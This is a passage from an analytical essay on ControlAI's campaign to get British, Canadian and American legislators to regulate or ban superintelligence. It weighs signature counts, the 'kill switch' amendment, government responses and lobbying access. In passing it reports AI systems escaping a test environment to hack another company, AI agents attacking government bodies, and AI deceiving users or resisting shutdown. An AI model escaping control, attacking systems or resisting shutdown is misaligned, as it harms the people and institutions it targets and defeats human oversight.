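That is the largest effect the campaign's offer could have had on signatures there, and it is much closer to the effects that experiments find. It is still a respectable result for three people working on an unfamiliar subject.

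ControlAI could have learned more by approaching a random half of Westminster's legislators in the first year and the rest in the second. Anyone could then have compared how often the two halves raised superintelligence in Parliament during the first year. ControlAI could still do this in countries where it has only just started.

### The comparison with eight other campaigns

lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI's campaign with eight British campaigns they chose, and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient they had found. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that collaborates with ControlAI. ControlAI also had a chance to comment on their draft. The two disclose all of this and invite criticism.

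Several of the comparisons don't work well. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up local councillors, Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, and Results UK, an anti-poverty charity, counts members of parliamentary groups it supports. Three campaigns are closer. Zero Hour asks MPs and peers to back a climate and nature bill. The People's Pledge wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask called for a climate law. The monthly rates here are calculated from the post's figures:

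| Campaign | Supporters | Time taken | Supporters per month | MPs per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ControlAI | 125, including about 46 MPs | 16 months | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Zero Hour | 192 MPs and 54 peers | 5.5 years | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | 12 months | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| The Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 | 9.8 |

Among MPs alone, ControlAI recruited no faster than Zero Hour and less than half as fast as the People's Pledge. It recruited faster than Zero Hour only if peers and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, who have no vote in the Commons, count equally with MPs. The 16 months are counted from December 2024, and starting from García Martínez's first briefings in September lowers the overall rate to about 6.3 signatories a month.

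The post's own figures don't support two of its other claims. The first is that ControlAI had fewer resources than any comparable campaign, although the post lists only one or two people at Zero Hour working on Parliament. The second is that ControlAI reached 8.9 per cent of all parliamentarians. That figure seems to divide all 125 signatories by the number of members at Westminster alone. Counting only Westminster signatories would give the 6.6 per cent calculated above, slightly below the 6.8 per cent of councillors who signed the Palestine pledge.

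There is also a good argument in ControlAI's favour, which is that it had to explain the problem before it could ask for anything. Voters and politicians already knew about climate change and the European Union when the campaigns on those issues began, and most had opinions. The People's Pledge had Boris Johnson's signature within ten days and a sympathetic press. The Big Ask's total also consists of signatures on an early day motion, a kind of parliamentary petition that is easy for an MP to sign. But lgonza and the co-author rate ControlAI's request as demanding, the same rating they give Zero Hour's. This is generous, because Zero Hour wants MPs to support a specific bill, while ControlAI's statement supports regulation without specifying what it should contain.

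A bigger problem is that gathering signatures doesn't always lead to a law. The Big Ask helped produce the Climate Change Act of 2008, but Zero Hour has not got its bill through, despite having almost twice as many supporters as ControlAI. All eight campaigns were well known and relatively successful, so the comparison can't show how often a campaign with 125 signatures leads to a law. Still, lgonza and the co-author conclude that funding ControlAI is among the most cost-effective options for people who take extinction from superintelligence seriously. Their evidence is about how quickly campaigns recruit supporters, but the conclusion also requires an estimate of what the signatures will achieve.

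### The shutdown amendment and the bill to ban superintelligence

The campaign's first results in Parliament were speeches in two Lords debates on the risks in January 2026. In the second, on 29 January, a speaker cited nuclear treaties and the Chemical Weapons Convention as precedents for international action, according to Westminster Brief. The government's position hardly changed. Narayan (2025), then a junior technology minister, had said in a written answer in December, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the possibility of superintelligence must be taken seriously. Westminster Brief reports that on 3 February a minister told the Lords the government would legislate "where necessary", but carefully and without stifling innovation.

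In March, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill to protect essential services. ControlAI advised on the text. The amendment would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, defined as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale harm to life, infrastructure or national security. It would also have required the minister to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence. Eleven MPs from three parties cosponsored it, far fewer than had signed the statement, though ControlAI may not have asked everyone.

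In July, Sobel was still urging the Lords to take up this "kill switch" in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*. By early September, some peers were calling for emergency powers of this kind (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government then rejected the idea, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere (Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, summarising a BBC report).

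On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* gives its purpose as preventing anyone from developing such systems in the United Kingdom. The bill would create criminal offences, restrict work that could lead to superintelligence and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which allows an MP outside the government to make a short speech for a new law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that bills introduced this way very rarely pass, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack the government's support.

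Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill. The government said the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The letter is better evidence of commitment than ControlAI's original statement because it supports a specific and drastic law. The statement, a general call for regulation, had 93 Westminster signatories in May, so the demand for a ban attracted about three-quarters as many names. However, the two lists may not contain the same people, and by September AI had been in the news for weeks.

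Narayan, by then AI minister, said he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the data centres and its copyright law made training the most advanced models illegal. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) said the copyright claim overstated the law. A company that trains a model on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but that is different from a ban.

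### What the government did

The government did act in October, though it chose its own measures. On the 12th, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that officials were planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. He also said the government was considering how the cyber bill could better address AI cyberattacks and loss of control, for example by having organisations report near misses. A week later, the government proposed an amendment to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that the new clause would let the government inspect AI companies and require them to test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse.

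ControlAI may have influenced the October clause, but officials could easily have thought of it themselves. Sobel's amendment to the same bill, seven months earlier, also tried to make the government study the causes of AI emergencies. However, the amendment's main point was the power to shut systems down, which the October clause doesn't include, and investigating accidents is a common idea.

Recent events are also a strong rival explanation for the new measures. In July OpenAI disclosed that AI systems it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Breese describes later reports of AI agents attacking government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada, and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, who said AI companies were failing to act responsibly. Burnham had also just become prime minister and given the AI minister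 a place at cabinet meetings. Narayan justifies the new measures by citing the growing ability of AI agents to act on their own. The statement doesn't mention Sobel or ControlAI, but ministers rarely credit a campaign whose main demand they have refused.

García Martínez herself names two outside causes of growing interest: harms such as sexualised deepfakes have become harder to ignore, and AI is visibly advancing. She wrote before the Hugging Face attack, which Sobel used as an argument for his bill.

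News and briefings may also have reinforced each other. An MP who had already been briefed would have understood the July attack sooner and known what to ask for, and Sobel had an amendment ready. If so, the campaign's effect depended on an event it didn't control. Researchers could look for this by checking whether legislators briefed before July spoke up more after the attack than similar colleagues who hadn't been briefed, although prior interest could explain some of the difference.

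At most, the public record shows that the campaign put superintelligence on Parliament's agenda earlier and gave supporters something specific to propose. It doesn't show that the campaign changed what ministers did in October. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still found that Britain had no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI. It listed ten gaps, including the lack of compulsory incident reporting and of a power to halt the use of a model. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, had asked for a new AI law and a single regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

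### Who meets the ministers

ControlAI mostly briefs legislators who aren't in the government, while companies concentrate on ministers. lgonza and a co-author counted published meetings about AI between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025. They found at least 530 between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters, including 314 (about five a week) at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which led on AI policy. ControlAI had about one ministerial meeting in the same period, and none at that department.

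The count at the lead department was 8.7 industry voices for every one from outside the industry. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for everyone outside the industry. These numbers don't quite match, since 8.7 times 28 is about 244 rather than 314, but either way the industry had far more access than anyone else.

lgonza and the co-author attach some sensible caveats. Comparing companies' meetings with ministers to a campaign's meetings with backbenchers isn't like for like. The records leave out MPs' meetings, special advisers' meetings and informal contact. And meeting companies is part of a minister's job, so a meeting isn't evidence of undue influence.

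The ratio doesn't show what the companies asked for. Some meetings were probably about new data centres or government contracts, and some AI companies support certain kinds of regulation. Neither the meeting records nor ControlAI's signatures can show whether access changed a decision. In the experiments by Camp and colleagues, lobbyists who got legislators' attention had no detectable effect on the legislators' positions. Ministers may respond differently, though, and companies can offer them investment.

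### Briefing against new rules

In the United States, Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, according to an advocate's count that García Martínez quotes. Amazon had 126. These lobbyists also work on taxes, competition law and many other issues, so the total is a poor guide to how many lobbied on AI safety.

Opponents of regulation often want the government to do nothing, which makes their influence especially hard to prove. Britain's rejection of a kill switch is what a company opposed to regulation would want. But the government's stated reason was that the same models would remain available abroad, and officials could have reached that conclusion on their own.

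Legislators are likely to hear arguments like those in Smith's article against the October clause. She writes that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and needs quick access to them to repair its own software before attackers exploit the flaws. She cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the European Union.

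The gap between Britain and the EU is consistent with her argument that regulation slows access, since the EU has a broad AI law. But companies delayed some releases in Britain when it had no comparable law, so they must have had other reasons too, such as data protection rules or commercial priorities. The figures also don't measure how much a delay matters. A legislator would need to know whether the missing models were important and whether they arrived a week or a year late.

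Like ControlAI's briefings, this is advocacy for a position. A legislator who hears both gets two strong cases but may not hear from anyone who explains the options in between, such as compulsory reporting without a power to block models.

### Canada and the United States

ControlAI got results faster in Canada. One staff member met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and lgonza and Miotti both credit this work with leading to several parliamentary hearings on AI risk. Miotti testified, as did a colleague and researchers from other groups that worry about extinction.

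A hearing takes more effort than a signature, because a committee has to set aside time and put the evidence on the public record. Still, testimony by campaigners shows that legislators were willing to listen, not that they agreed. The evidence of the campaigners' influence would be stronger if a committee had said that they suggested the hearings, or had adopted a recommendation that no other witness made.

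In the United States, a campaign with just over one full-time-equivalent employee briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices over about nine months. These figures count meetings, so they don't show whether anyone changed position.

A bill similar to Sobel's followed in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations could carry 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026) writes in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill "faces long odds" in Congress. ControlAI has said it works with legislators in other countries on similar bans. But Cappelletti mentions only employees of AI companies and other experts as supporters of the bill, and Sanders may not have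 needed persuading.

### More advocates or more researchers

If briefings work, groups that worry about AI should arguably hire more people to hold them and fewer to write papers. A writer using the name Mass_Driver argued for this in a series of forum posts in May 2025, estimating that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate and calling this backwards. Mass_Driver thinks the core problem is that AI developers have bad private incentives, which a law could change but another paper doesn't. Somebody has to ask legislators for that law.

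García Martínez quotes examples from the posts of how little legislators knew. In December 2024, staff in at least five congressional offices were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. Two months later, a member of Congress didn't know that people can't simply read how a language model reaches its answers. García Martínez had the same experience in Britain, where legislators were surprised that no engineer had programmed AI systems to deceive users or resist being shut down.

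She agrees that advocacy urgently needs more money and people, but she doesn't think the ratio of researchers to advocates is the main thing to fix. She writes that research has to come first because someone must establish whether there is a problem and what might solve it. But past a certain point, spending another few months researching a small detail achieves less than talking to the people who can act.

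She also says that some of her colleagues with technical training are good at talking to politicians, though researchers have told her that such people are badly suited to it. She disagrees with researchers who say that advocates only repeat what researchers have found, because in her experience legislators' questions expose hard problems that take months to think through.

The evidence on what officials read supports part of Mass_Driver's case, since many reports reach almost nobody. The surprised offices also lacked the kind of simple fact that a briefing can supply. But the low number of advocates doesn't prove that adding another would be more useful than adding a researcher. One good study can supply material for hundreds of briefings, while each briefing takes another hour of somebody's time, so a field could need more of either. Mass_Driver and García Martínez are both advocates and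 may favor their own kind of work, as researchers probably would too.

Whether more research or more conversations would help depends on what is stopping a particular policy. If legislators haven't heard that whistleblowers at AI companies lack protection, another paper will probably achieve little, and 50 conversations might achieve a lot. If they have heard about superintelligence and want to know which law would reduce the danger, by how much and at what cost, an advocate can only answer once somebody has done the research. García Martínez's legislator who asked what to do about the problem was partly asking for a next step in Parliament. An adviser can suggest one on the spot, but it is much harder to say whether that step would make anyone safer.
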